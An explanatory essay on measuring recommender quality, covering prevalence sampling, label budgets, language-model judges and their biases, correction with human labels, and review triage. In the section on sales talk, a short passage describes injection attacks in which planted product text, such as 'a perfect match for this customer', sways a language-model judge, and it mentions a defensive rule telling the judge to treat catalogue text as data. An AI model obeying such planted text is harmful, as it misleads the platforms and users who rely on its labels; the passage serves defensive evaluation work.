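Pinterest has sampled its content this way every day for over a year, as Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. An item's chance of selection depends on its impressions multiplied by a risk score from Pinterest's safety models. The system adds a small constant to the score so that every item has some chance of selection. The estimator weights each sampled item by its impressions divided by its chance of selection, so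 the result still estimates the share of impressions that went to violating content.

One simulation tested how strongly to favour risky items, using a population of 300,000 items and 10,000 labels per trial. Using the risk score narrowed the 95% confidence interval by about 46% compared with using impressions alone, and squaring the score narrowed it by roughly another 15%. But raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, even though a fifth of the sampled items broke the rules. The 10,000 labels then had an effective sample size of only about 100.

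The simulation also covered a risk score that had become less accurate. The estimates stayed right on average, but the interval became 63% wider while the effective sample size barely changed. Pinterest therefore also tracks how many violations each sample contains. On the live service, using the risk score multiplied that number by 6 to 11, depending on the policy. Pinterest keeps the actual rates confidential, so outsiders can't check how much more precise its estimates became.

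### More users or more labels per user?

These calculations treat every label as a separate piece of evidence. But labels from one person tend to be alike, because someone who is easily pleased, or whom the recommender serves badly, affects all of that person's answers. If each user supplies *m* labels and any two of a user's labels have a correlation of ρ, then *n* labels are worth about

$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

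independent ones. Smucker and Chamani collected 31,236 labels from 51 people. If ρ were only 0.05, those would be worth about 990 independent labels for estimating an average over all users. Penha and colleagues doubt that 51 people are enough to represent the range of users' preferences.

Recruiting people costs money too, so asking everyone for a single label would be wasteful. If recruiting a user costs as much as *c* labels, the best number of labels per user is

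$$m = \sqrt{\frac{c\,(1-\rho)}{\rho}}$$

With *c* at 100 and ρ at 0.05, this is about 44 labels per user. At these prices, the budget for 51 users with 612 labels each would also cover 252 users with 44 labels each. The total would fall to about 11,000 labels, but they would give as much information as about 3,500 independent ones.

For a single estimate of how often recommendations are bad, a few dozen labels from each of several hundred people are usually better than hundreds from each of a few dozen. Smucker and Chamani had a good reason to ask each person for more labels, since they wanted a collection that could score recommenders nobody had built yet. The similarity between one person's labels also matters less when comparing two recommenders if the same people judge both.

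### Using one answer to choose the next question

A team that only wants to know which of two recommenders is better can often stop labelling early. Suppose two lists of ten films have seven films in common. Only the three films unique to each list can affect which list has the higher precision. If all three of the first list's unique films are good and the first one labelled from the second list's three is bad, the first list has the higher precision however the last two films would be labelled.

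Carterette, Allan and Sitaraman (2006), in *Minimal Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation*, turned this idea into a method for search engines:

1. For each unlabelled document, calculate how much a label could change the difference between two systems' average precision.
2. Ask a person to label the document with the largest expected effect.
3. Estimate the probability that the remaining documents would reverse the result, and stop when it falls below 5%.

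Judging a document can greatly affect the comparison between two systems if one ranks it first and the other tenth, but has little effect if both rank it ninth. To rank more than two systems, the method picks the document with the largest effect on any pair.

Six people used the method to compare eight search systems on 60 topics. They made 2,200 judgments in about 15 hours of combined work, whereas pooling the top 100 results would have required 18,537. The resulting ranking matched the one from 200 fully judged topics, except that the two weakest systems swapped places. The systems were in the right order after 250 judgments, but the estimated confidence was then 71%, too low for the team to know that the order was right.

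The method is much worse at measuring how good the systems are. It assumes that every unlabelled document has a 50% chance of being relevant, which pulls the systems' scores together. Their estimated average precision ranged from 0.158 to 0.194, compared with 0.109 to 0.296 on the fully judged topics. The assumption also affects the stopping rule. In a large catalogue most items are a poor match for any one user, so an evaluator would need a more realistic probability, perhaps one that depends on each item's rank.

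Other methods try to find as many good items as possible. Losada and colleagues proposed one in *Feeling Lucky?* and developed it in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Adjudicating Documents in Pooling-Based Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems*. In a multi-armed bandit problem, a gambler chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts. Each system in the pool is treated as a machine, and each good item as a payout. If seven of the first ten labelled items from system P are good and only two of the first ten from Q, a bandit method takes most of its next labels from P's list. It still tries Q occasionally in case Q's early items were unrepresentative.

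This suits a team that needs many known good items, for instance to measure recall, but the labelled items no longer represent the pool. If 70% of P's items and 20% of Q's are good, and P supplies four-fifths of the labelled items, 60% of the labelled items will be good, compared with 45% if the two systems had supplied equal numbers. Q also ends up with more unlabelled items, so an evaluator who counts those as bad will make Q look worse than it is. One safeguard is to reserve part of the budget for a random sample of each system's list and use only that sample to compare the two systems' precision.

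Active testing estimates an error rate by selecting cases adaptively. In *Active Testing*, Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) train a second model, called a surrogate, to predict where the model under test will go wrong, and select cases in proportion to the predicted error. With perfect predictions, which would make labels unnecessary, a single label would give the average error exactly, because each case's error divided by its chance of selection would be the same.

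Since the method deliberately seeks out mistakes, a plain average of the labelled errors would be too high. Kossen and colleagues give the *m*th of *M* labels, from a pool of *N* cases, the weight

$$v_m = 1 + \left(\frac{u_m}{q_m} - 1\right)\frac{N-M}{N-m}$$

where $q_m$ is the chance of picking that case at that step, and $u_m$ is what the chance would be if all the remaining cases were equally likely. If the two chances are the same, the weight is 1. In a large pool, a case with twice the usual chance of selection gets a weight of about a half. The researchers also give every case a minimum chance, so that a mistake by the surrogate can't produce an enormous weight.

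On two sets of images, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling, and on a harder set about half. In another test, selecting cases by the model's own uncertainty gave a worse estimate than random sampling, because the model was confident about some of its mistakes and the method rarely picked them. This is a reason not to let a recommender's own scores decide which recommendations people check. A different kind of model can be a better surrogate for choosing them, even if it is no more accurate, because it makes different mistakes.

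The method may save fewer judgments for recommendations. Whether someone likes a film depends partly on mood, so errors are harder to predict than for pictures of shoes and aeroplanes. The method also assumes that the model stays the same during the test, which the follow-up *Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022) states explicitly. A platform that retrains its recommender every day would have to finish the test on a saved copy. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) combines the weighted labels with machine predictions, and warns that replacing the labels with predictions generally gives a biased estimate.

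### The rates that platforms publish

Most platforms that publish prevalence figures use simpler methods. Meta's *Prevalence* explains that the company draws random samples of views and has people label the content, with extra sampling of places where some kinds of violation are more common. Two people may review the same item, and a third settles any disagreement. These are some recent figures from Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) and Google's *Transparency Report*:

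| Content | Earlier share of views | Later share of views |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube, all violations except spam | 0.63–0.72% (Q4 2017) | 0.08–0.09% (Q4 2024) |
| Facebook, adult nudity and sexual activity | 0.10–0.11% (Q4 2025) | 0.07–0.08% (Q2 2026) |
| Facebook, violent and graphic content | 0.15–0.16% (Q4 2025) | 0.20–0.21% (Q2 2026) |
| Instagram, violent and graphic content | 0.09–0.10% (Q4 2025) | 0.14–0.15% (Q2 2026) |

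Meta attributes the fall in nudity to language models that helped it find more violations, and the rise in violent content to world events.

For the rarest violations, Meta finds too few cases to give a range and reports only an upper limit, with 0.04% of views for terrorist propaganda as its example. At that limit, a billion views could include 400,000 violations. A simple random sample of about 7,500 views with no violations would be enough to support it, so a low limit may mostly reflect how many views the company labelled.

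The published ranges cover only sampling error, not mistakes by the people who label the sample. At the end of 2025, measured nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributes the rise to improvements in its reviewers' training and workflow (*Integrity Reports, H1 2026*, 2026). The two ranges don't overlap, although users may have been seeing no more nudity than before. Small mistakes matter a lot when violations are rare. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if the true prevalence is 0.1%, wrongly flagging one harmless item in 1,000 almost doubles the measured rate. Labelling more views would narrow the range but wouldn't correct for these mistakes.

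The rules also change. Google tightened its online gambling policy in early 2025, which slightly raised YouTube's violative view rate, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. Google also keeps revising how it calculates the rate. The rate halved in one quarter of 2021, from 0.19–0.21% to 0.09–0.11%, and the figures alone can't show how much of the drop was a real improvement. Meta's latest figures need similar caution, because the company said in March 2026 that its next reports would use AI to help measure prevalence.

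These rates are also a poor guide to the quality of recommendations. They count all views of content that breaks the rules, including views of videos that people searched for, and they exclude content that is allowed but unsuitable, such as the dieting videos in the TikTok case.

### Small groups and rare, severe harms

Facebook (2019) compared prevalence to the concentration of nitrogen dioxide in the air. The comparison is apt, but it also shows that prevalence can miss local problems, since a city's average can be low while the air beside one school is dangerous.

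Suppose 0.1% of all views come from teenagers who are recovering from an eating disorder, and 2% of those views break the rules, while the overall rate is 0.100%. If the teenagers' rate doubled to 4%, the overall rate would rise to 0.102%, which is too small to notice in figures that companies round to a hundredth of a percentage point. A random sample of 4,000 views a day would include about four from this group. After a quarter, the estimate for the group would still have a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points.

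Pinterest uses a single daily sample to estimate separate rates by country, by the age of the content and by the part of the app where people saw it. This is efficient for large groups, but a group that hardly appears in the sample gets few labels. A platform worried about a small group has to sample that group separately, which requires knowing who belongs to it. If the group is people with a condition such as an eating disorder, identifying them could itself invade their privacy.

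Prevalence also doesn't show how many people are affected. Dieting videos were equally common on platforms P and Q, but P showed a few to each of its 1,000 users while Q showed them to only 50 people. Dobi and colleagues suggest measuring the share of users who see at least one violation, by sampling users first and then some of each user's impressions, but leave this for future work. For the dieting videos, that share would be 100% on P and 5% on Q. This makes Q look much better, so a platform would also need to report how many people see a lot of violations.

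A percentage can make a large total look small. When YouTube disclosed its violative view rate, it declined to say how many views that was, according to the NZ Herald. YouTube argued that a percentage puts the problem in context. A percentage is reasonable for judging whether its systems are improving, but the number of people harmed depends on the total. At the latest rate in the table, every billion views would include 800,000 to 900,000 violative views.

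Finally, prevalence gives every violation the same weight. Meta states that its metric assumes harm is proportional to views, so a glimpse of nudity counts as much as a video that encourages suicide. An alternative is to give each label a severity score for the harm done by one such impression, and estimate the average score.

Accounting for severity can change the sampling substantially. Suppose that 0.2% of ordinary impressions are mildly harmful, with a severity of 1. Another 0.1% of all impressions go to people in a crisis, and one in 1,000 of those is severely harmful, with a severity of 1,000. The severe cases are one in a million of all impressions but cause a third of the total harm. If the platform ignores severity, Neyman allocation gives the people in a crisis less than one of every 1,000 labels. If it uses the standard deviation of the severity scores instead, they get about 415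 of every 1,000. Even 415 labels would include a severe case only about a third of the time, so the platform would need several thousand labels from this group to estimate its rate of severe harm.

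## Can language models do most of the judging?

Collecting several thousand labels for one small group of users would strain most review budgets, so many teams now ask a language model for labels. A language-model judge receives instructions, the user's history and a description of an item, and returns a relevance label, often with a one-sentence explanation. Liu, Regulagedda and colleagues (2026), in *SAER*, describe a judge at Amazon that compared two recommenders for 200 customers in about 30 minutes for $28. They estimate that crowd workers would have charged $108 to $153, though Amazon's engineers usually do such reviews and cost far more.

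A judge can also label any item on any list, so a new recommender need not lose credit because nobody has labelled its picks.

### Poor labels and good rankings

Penha and colleagues compared GPT-5's judgments with those of the participants in Smucker and Chamani's film collection. They gave the model up to 1,000 films from a participant's history and the details of one more film, and asked it to score how interested the person would be in watching that film, from 0 to 7. They then took pairs of films, one that interested the participant and one that didn't, and checked which one the model had scored higher.

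The judge put 56% of the pairs in the right order, tied 26% and reversed 18%. Leaving out the ties, it was right about three times in four. When the researchers had it score eleven qualities, such as genre and pacing, and added up the scores, ties fell to 3%. The share of pairs in the right order rose to 69%, but reversals also rose, to 27%. These figures suggest that the newly broken ties went the right way only about 58% of the time.

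Film details made surprisingly little difference. Agreement was 55% with only titles, probably because the model's training data already covered most of the films. It would not cover a new video by an unknown creator.

Penha and colleagues also ranked 14 recommenders with the judge's labels and compared the result with the ranking from the participants' own labels:

| Judge's labels per user | Kendall's tau | Tau with extra weight on the top places |
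|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| 50 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| 200 | 0.84 | 0.92 |

A tau of 0.87 is close to the usual standard of 0.90 and means that about one pair of recommenders in 15 changes order. As with the external assessors in Lu's study, many individual errors averaged out. The lack of any gain beyond 100 labels suggests that the judge makes the remaining errors consistently.

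However, the two rankings would agree somewhat whatever labels the judge gave, because both counted every unlabelled film as bad, as in Lu's study. Ranking the systems with random labels would have shown how much of the 0.87 comes from this. The judge also labelled only films that participants had already labelled, so the study did not test the judge's main advantage, which is that it can label the rest.

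*LLM-as-a-Judge for Reliable and Explainable Offline Evaluation in Top-K Recommendation* (Que, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared a judge's ranking of recommenders with rankings based on labels that depend less on what a recommender had shown. One set of labels came from the nearly complete Kuaishou data, where a video counted as good if the user had watched it at least twice. The other came from Coat, in which 290 shoppers each rated 16 randomly chosen coats. For Kuaishou, the judge's ranking had a tau of 0.43 to 0.71 with the label-based ranking, depending on the measure, while the ranking from ordinary held-out logs had a tau of 0.14 to 0.29. For Coat, tau was 0.21 to 0.79 for the judge and −0.57 to 0.21 for the logs.

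The judge did better than the logs every time but never reached 0.90. It also needed a reasonable amount of history. When Que and colleagues kept only a tenth of each shopper's history (one or two coats), the judge's ranking by nDCG had a tau of −0.21, so a platform that wants to know how well it serves new users will have to ask them.

### Telling good systems apart

A judge can have a high tau overall and still agree poorly with people about the systems a team might launch. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) examines 75 entries to a 2024 search competition run by TREC, a long-standing evaluation programme. Other researchers had concluded from the same competition that a judge called UMBRELA could replace human assessors, because its ranking of the entries and the human ranking had a tau of 0.89. Among the 20 entries that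 people rated best, tau was only 0.51, which means that people and the judge disagreed on about a quarter of the pairs. The overall tau is higher because it includes comparisons between weak and strong systems, which are easy to tell apart.

Some of this disagreement may be noise, since people had judged only 27 queries. The film study's weighted tau of 0.94 is more encouraging, but the recommenders in that study differed widely, and a platform more often chooses between two versions of the same network.

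In *RecoAtlas* (Aouali, Vasile and colleagues, 2026), a language model judge's scores seem not to have reflected a change that mattered. The researchers gave a shopping agent search tools trained on customers' behaviour. Each request about musical instruments was based on products that one real customer had rated highly within the same week. The share of these products that the agent found rose from 8.05% to 11.61%, but the judge's average relevance score went from 0.872 to 0.864, a difference well within the margin of error.

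The judge may be correct. An agent gets no credit for suggesting a different set of guitar strings that is just as good as the one the person bought, so the new tools may have helped it guess purchases without improving its advice. Either way, a team that relied only on the judge would have seen no reason to launch the new tools.

### Twenty employees and a podcast recommender

Penha and colleagues, who work at Spotify, also used a judge while developing a podcast recommender. It scored the top five podcasts for each of 100 users. Two versions of the recommender produced these results:

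| Measure | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on logged data | 0.512 | 0.295 |
| Judge's score | 0.734 | 0.890 |
| Preference among 20 employees | 0.286 | 0.524 |

Model 2 included a correction for popularity bias, and evaluations on logged data tend to underrate such models. The employees agreed with the judge, which fits this explanation.

The panel is too small to be conclusive. If the employees' figures are shares of votes, they fit a split of about 11 to 6, with the rest undecided. Even if people had no preference between the models, a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time. If the true preference were 11 to 6, the company would need about 85 decided votes for an 80% chance of detecting it. Employees may also have different tastes from other listeners. The panel gave a good reason to try Model 2 on real users, but Penha and colleagues report no live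 test result and say that connecting such scores to live results needs further work.

### Comparing a judge with people

Amazon's judge has been through a live test. It gives Claude 4.5 Sonnet six months of a customer's purchases and their recent searches and clicks. The model first grades a list of ten products as a good, partial or poor match, then chooses between the lists from two recommenders. Such judges sometimes favour whichever list comes first, so Liu and colleagues ran every comparison twice, reversing the order the second time. The model chose the same list both times for 88% of customers, and the researchers counted the rest as ties.

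The language model judge preferred a recommender based on what people buy together for 51.5% of customers, and one based on similar product descriptions for 33%. In a four-week test with more than 10 million impressions, the first recommender's click-through rate was 18.4% higher than the second's. This is only one correct prediction about two very different recommenders, and a random guess would have had an even chance of being right. Liu and colleagues say that it "cannot establish a general predictive relationship".

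They also report that the judge agreed with people better than people agreed with one another. Two developers graded the same lists. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the developers' agreement with each other was 0.38, and the judge's agreement with their combined label was 0.58. The combined label took the harsher grade whenever the developers differed, so the judge was compared with a different standard from the one used for each developer. A fair test would compare the judge and a person with the same panel, leaving out that person's own labels. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) did this for ratings of how well summaries describe computer code. On the summaries people disagreed about, a human tested the same way showed the same apparent advantage as GPT-4-turbo.

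Simple percentages of agreement are even less informative here. The judge graded 85% of the lists as partial matches. Grading every list as a partial match would have agreed with one developer 75% of the time and the other 70.5%, while the developers agreed with each other 70% of the time.

Liu and colleagues got a stronger result in 100 cases that paired a customer's real recommendations with a list meant for somebody else. The judge picked the real list 91 times, and the developers picked it 78 and 73 times. The prompt mattered a lot, since the judge scored 74 when the prompt was just a generic question about which list was better.

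How well a judge agrees with people also depends on which people. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with ratings from two panels. The scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts' ratings but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowd workers' ratings. The crowd workers' combined ratings were reliable, so noise doesn't explain the gap. For recommendations, the user's judgment is the one that matters. Penha and colleagues had labels from users, while Liu and colleagues had labels from two people who build recommenders.

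### Why agreement among models is not accuracy

Some researchers use no human judges. *No-Human in the Loop* introduces ScalingEval, a benchmark that uses 36 language models to assess recommendations of products that go together. It treats the models' majority vote as the correct answer and scores each model by how well it matches that vote.

Suppose 30 of the 36 models make the same mistakes on 20 of 100 product pairs and are right about the other 80. Those 30 form the majority, so each scores 100% for agreeing with it. A model that is right about all 100 pairs scores only 80% and ranks below all 30. Shared mistakes don't average out, whether the raters are models or people, and language models are likely to share mistakes because they learn from much of the same text.

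Disagreement between models is more informative than agreement, because if two models give different answers, at least one is wrong. ScalingEval found strong consensus on electronics and sports equipment but persistent disagreement on clothing and food. A team could reasonably collect more of its human labels for clothing and food, but it would still need some for electronics.

Asking the same model again doesn't solve the problem either, because a judge can be consistent and still be wrong. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), judges gave the same verdict on repeated trials 86% of the time, but different models agreed only 76% of the time.

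Training on human labels can make a language model a better judge. *RecGPT Technical Report* (2025) found that off-the-shelf models judged its recommendation tasks poorly, and that further training on human judgments largely fixed this. In *Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment in Product Search*, Mehrdad, Mohapatra and colleagues (2024) trained judges on about six million human labels from Walmart. When they replayed 718 past decisions about changes to Walmart's search engine, the models' comparisons matched the human ones in up to 89% of cases and never reversed a decision to launch. However, search is easier to judge than recommendation because the query states what the shopper wants, and few companies have six million labels.

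### When the judge is part of the recommender

A judge, like a recommender, has to decide whether an item suits a user. If both use the same language model, a high score may only show that the model's outputs are consistent. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) proposes tests and guardrails for such problems. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* gives a deliberately silly example. If evaluators define the relevant documents as the top 20 results from BM25, an old keyword-matching method, then BM25 gets a perfect score.

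Clarke and Dietz demonstrate the problem with an entry that a team at Clarke's university built to exploit automatic judging. The team had a language model grade the results of 15 preliminary searches and ordered the documents by those grades. The entry ranked 5th with UMBRELA's labels and 28th with human labels. Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every entry used UMBRELA as its last ranking step. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 on nDCG with UMBRELA's labels, but 0.68 to 0.72 with human labels. Among the top five systems, the rankings from the two sets of labels had a tau of −0.40.

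In the same simulation, using UMBRELA this way also improved the results as judged by people, and Dietz stresses that such gains are real. So the judge can help improve a system, but it can't measure how much the system gains from using it. Dietz adds that a successful check covers only systems like those in the check. None of the 14 film recommenders used a language model, so the tau of 0.87 is little evidence about how GPT-5 would judge a recommender built on GPT-5.

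*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) recommends two safeguards: using several judges from different companies and having people check a representative sample. It found that judges clearly favour rankings made by language models, but found no evidence of bias against AI-written text. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* replies that each of the usual safeguards addresses only one way the problem can arise. Different judges are still worth using because they can reveal a preference that only one model has, but detecting a preference they all share takes human labels.

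Aouali and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk in their own benchmark. GPT-5.6 checked the sets of products, wrote the shopping requests and served as the judge, and a version of the same model came first in all four product categories.

### Memory, fame and sales talk

A judge's training data may also include the test answers. MovieLens ratings are public, and Penha and colleagues cite evidence that language models have memorised some of them. They reduced the risk by using newer labels available only to researchers who agree not to share them.

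Otero and Parapar used the public ratings to test a language model as a judge. Its ratings were off by 0.6 to 1.1 stars on average, depending on the prompt, but its ranking of 31 recommenders had a tau of at least 0.92 with the ranking from people's ratings. The judge's memory of the public ratings may have contributed to this agreement. When it also labelled films that the users had not rated, tau fell to about 0.8. This drop may not be a failure, because the ranking from people's ratings was itself biased towards popular films.

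To test for popularity bias, Otero and Parapar ranked the recommenders by quality and by the popularity of their suggestions, then measured the correlation (tau) between the two rankings. When the judge received both a user's ratings and a written summary of that user's taste, using it to fill in missing film labels lowered tau by about 0.2. With only the ratings, the results were mixed. Otero and Parapar suggest that a list of famous films leads the model to favour other famous films, while a summary such as "likes complex science fiction" does so less. The benefit also depends on the catalogue. On a collection of 10,000 popular books, adding the judge's labels often raised tau, by up to 0.18.

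Filling gaps in human labels with a judge's labels can also distort comparisons between recommenders. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) notes that judges tend to give higher relevance labels than people do. If people label the familiar items and a judge labels the rest, a recommender scores higher just by suggesting items that no person has labelled. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* therefore advises against using a judge only to fill gaps in human labels, as Otero and Parapar did in one of their two tests. Having the judge label everything treats all recommenders alike, although the scores will still be too high.

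Overly generous labels from a language model matter less when choosing between systems than when measuring how good one is. *NormasTCU* (2026), a study of document search in Brazilian Portuguese, found a language model judge adequate for comparing systems by nDCG over the top ten results but not by precision. Raising every label inflates precision but may hardly change nDCG.

Sellers could exploit a judge more directly, because it bases its labels on text they write. Clarke and Dietz cite experiments in which text planted in a document led language models to label it relevant when it was not. A seller could likewise add "a perfect match for this customer" to a product description. Aouali and colleagues instruct their judge to treat catalogue text as data, not instructions, which is sensible but won't stop every attack. A platform can also have the judge label a sample of products with and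 without their descriptions, and have a person review those whose labels change a lot. Sales talk can also sway human raters, but sellers can't test thousands of wordings on them.

### Correcting the judge with human labels

A platform can use a biased judge if people measure the bias. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a method for this in 2023 called prediction-powered inference. The judge labels a large number *N* of cases, and both people and the judge label a small random sample of *n* cases. The estimated rate of bad recommendations is

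$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j - f_j)$$

where $f$ is the judge's label and $y$ is the human label, each 1 for a bad recommendation and 0 otherwise. The judge's average over many cases gives a first estimate, and the average difference between human and judge on the sample corrects it. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{N} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(y-f)}{n}}$$

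Suppose people label 500 recommendations and find 20 bad ones, or 4%. With those labels alone, the standard error is 0.88 percentage points. The platform also has 50,000 labels from a judge. The table shows what it gains with a weak judge and with a strong one:

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Cases wrongly flagged as bad | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Bad cases missed, as a share of all cases | 0.8% | 0.4% |
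| Rate according to the judge | 6.4% | 4.2% |
| Correction from the human sample | −2.4 points | −0.2 points |
| Corrected estimate | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Standard error | 0.89 points | 0.46 points |

The strong judge halves the standard error. Halving it with human labels alone would take about 1,850 of them. The weak judge adds nothing, even though it is right in about 96% of cases. A judge that never flagged anything would be right about as often. Without the correction, the weak judge's estimate of 6.4% would be badly wrong but look very precise, with a standard error of only 0.11 points.

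As a rough rule, this version of the method helps only if the judge's error rate is lower than the rate being measured. That is feasible when the rate being measured is 4%, but very hard for a failure that affects one impression in 10,000. For failures that rare, the platform would also have to sample risky cases more heavily.

A later refinement makes even the weak judge somewhat useful by multiplying the judge's labels by a factor between 0 and 1 in both parts of the formula. A factor of 0 leaves only the human labels. For the weak judge, the best factor is about 0.49, which lowers the standard error to 0.69 points. Adding about 300 human labels would have the same effect.

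The correction treats the human labels as the truth, so it can't remove people's mistakes. The platform also has to draw the sample at random from the recommendations it wants to measure. If a new version of the recommender uses the same model as the judge, the platform needs a new human sample from that version to measure how much the judge overrates it. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found a similar routine among the teams it interviewed that use judges for other AI products. People on these teams review the cases where the judge has low confidence, and some teams also have them check a random share of the confident ones.

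The people who label the sample should not see the judge's labels before giving their own. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* warns that busy reviewers tend to approve whatever the machine proposes, which Dietz and colleagues call the rubber-stamp effect. In the example, if reviewers accepted half of the weak judge's mistakes, the corrected estimate would be 5.2% instead of 4%.

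### Confidence intervals for rankings

*Reliable Confidence Intervals for Information Retrieval Evaluation Using Generative A.I.* (Oosterhuis et al., 2024) extends this approach from simple rates to ranking measures. Discounted cumulative gain is a weighted sum of the labels in a list, so the same correction works for whole lists. If the judge's labels give an average gain of 3.2 across all lists, and human labels give an average 0.4 lower than the judge's on the lists people checked, the corrected average is 2.8. A mistake about the first item affects the result about 3.5 times as much as the same mistake about the tenth, so the judge's accuracy matters most near the top of the list.

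The bootstrap is a common way to calculate a confidence interval. It repeatedly resamples the data to measure how much the average varies. When it is applied only to a judge's labels, it measures random variation but treats every label as correct, so the interval can be narrow and centred on the wrong value. Oosterhuis and colleagues found that their own intervals reflected both the variation and the judge's bias better than bootstrap intervals did.

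Their second method, based on a technique called conformal risk control, can give each list its own interval. It calculates an optimistic and a pessimistic score from the judge's predictions, and uses the human-labelled lists to set how far apart the two must be to contain the true score as often as required. The interval is wider when the judge's predictions are less certain, so a team can see which lists most need a person's attention.

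## Which recommendations should go to a human reviewer?

Triage means deciding which individual cases a human reviewer sees, and in what order. A team that wants to catch and fix errors should give its reviewers the cases where their time prevents the most harm. These are not always the cases with wide intervals, where the judge is unsure.

### Expected loss

The expected loss from a recommendation is

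$$p \times s \times n$$

where *p* is the probability that it is an error, *s* is its severity per impression and *n* is the number of impressions the platform expects it to get. Suppose a video platform has time to review only one of these:

| Recommendation | Probability of error | Severity | Expected impressions | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gory clip | 0.9 | 5 | 200 | 900 |
| Clickbait video | 0.6 | 1 | 20,000 | 12,000 |
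| Possible scam | 0.1 | 100 | 5,000 | 50,000 |

A platform that reviews the most likely error first would pick the gory clip. If it started with the most uncertain prediction, it would pick the clickbait video, because 0.6 is the closest to an even chance. Ranking by expected loss puts the possible scam first, even though the reviewer will find nothing wrong nine times out of ten. A manager who counts errors found per hour will see this as wasted effort.

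A review can only prevent harm that hasn't happened yet. If the possible scam will get most of its views within the hour and a verdict takes an hour, perhaps 500 of the 5,000 impressions will remain, and the expected loss that a review could prevent falls from 50,000 to 5,000. The clickbait video should then go first, because people will go on watching it for weeks. The platform should also multiply the preventable loss by the chance that the reviewer recognises the error, and divide it by the time the review takes. Even without the delay, if checking the company behind the possible scam takes ten minutes and checking the clickbait takes one, reviewing the scam addresses an expected loss of 5,000 per minute, compared with 12,000 for the clickbait.

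These figures also assume that the platform keeps showing an item until a person objects. A recommender can instead withhold a doubtful item and show something else. Suppose withholding a good video causes a loss of 1 per impression. Withholding the possible scam then has an expected loss of 0.9 × 5,000 = 4,500, far less than the 50,000 from showing it. For the clickbait video, the expected loss is 8,000 from withholding and 12,000 from showing. For the gory clip, it is 20 from withholding and 900 from showing. The platform should therefore withhold all three and use reviews to release the good ones. A review can save up to 8,000 for the clickbait video and 4,500 for the possible scam, so reviewers should check the clickbait first. The platform often loses little by withholding an item because it has thousands of others to show, though the decision may matter more to the creator of a harmless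 video.

### Who decides how bad an error is?

In the original ranking, the possible scam comes first because somebody gave scams a severity of 100. It would stay ahead of the clickbait video at any severity above 24, so the severity could be four times too high without changing the order. The estimated probability could also be about four times too high. But if only 2% of the items that the model rates at 0.1 are scams, the expected loss is 10,000 and the clickbait should have gone first. Small probabilities are hard to estimate, and a high severity magnifies any error in them.

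Meta ranks posts for review in a similar way, according to Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues (2022), in *Bandits for Online Calibration*. The value of reviewing a violating post is

$$(\text{predicted future views} + \text{constant}) \times \text{severity}$$

The company assigns a severity to every type of violation. The constant added to expected views stops severe posts with small audiences from sinking to the bottom of the queue. If the constant were 1,000, a post with a severity of 100 and only 10 expected views would score 101,000, compared with 1,000 without the constant.

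In *QUEST*, a description of Facebook's review queues, Makhijani, Shah and colleagues (2021) point out that a post's severity is unknown until someone reviews it. The platform therefore has to predict it. If a post has a 5% chance of being terrorist propaganda, with a severity of 100, and a 40% chance of being nudity, with a severity of 2, its expected severity is 5.8, and most of that comes from the less likely violation.

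Assigning a single severity score to each type of violation works poorly for recommendations, because the harm often depends on who is watching. It also lets the company that profits from views decide which harms count most. A platform could test how much the ranking depends on its own scores by ranking the same queue with several sets of scores, including some drawn up by users or clinicians. Cases that rank near the top every time can go straight to a reviewer, and the company would only need to justify its scores for the others.

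### Letting the model decide the easy cases

Many platforms let a model decide most cases and send the rest to people. In selective prediction, the model decides only when its confidence is above a threshold. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity* by fact-checking 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI checker judged each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of judgments that matched its most common answer.

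| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI checker | 87.7% |
| AI checker, with people deciding when its confidence is 0.62 or less | 89.3% |

In the combined system, people decided 280 sentences. They were right on 71.3% of them, while the AI checker was right on 60.5%. The combination worked because people's accuracy fell less than the checker's on the hard cases. The gain is probably slightly overstated, since the researchers chose 0.62 as one of the best thresholds on the same sentences they used to measure it. Getting the majority vote also took more than five human ratings per sentence.

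Selective prediction chooses recommendations for human review based only on the model's confidence, not on whether a person would do better. Suppose a model's confidence is 70% for a joke and 80% for a medical video, while reviewers are right about 60% of jokes and 95% of medical videos. Selective prediction would send the joke to a reviewer first, although the reviewer is more likely than the model to get it wrong.

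Learning to defer takes the reviewer's accuracy into account. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that the fewest errors result from handing over a case *x* whenever

$$\max_y P(y \mid x) \;\le\; P(\text{the expert is right} \mid x)$$

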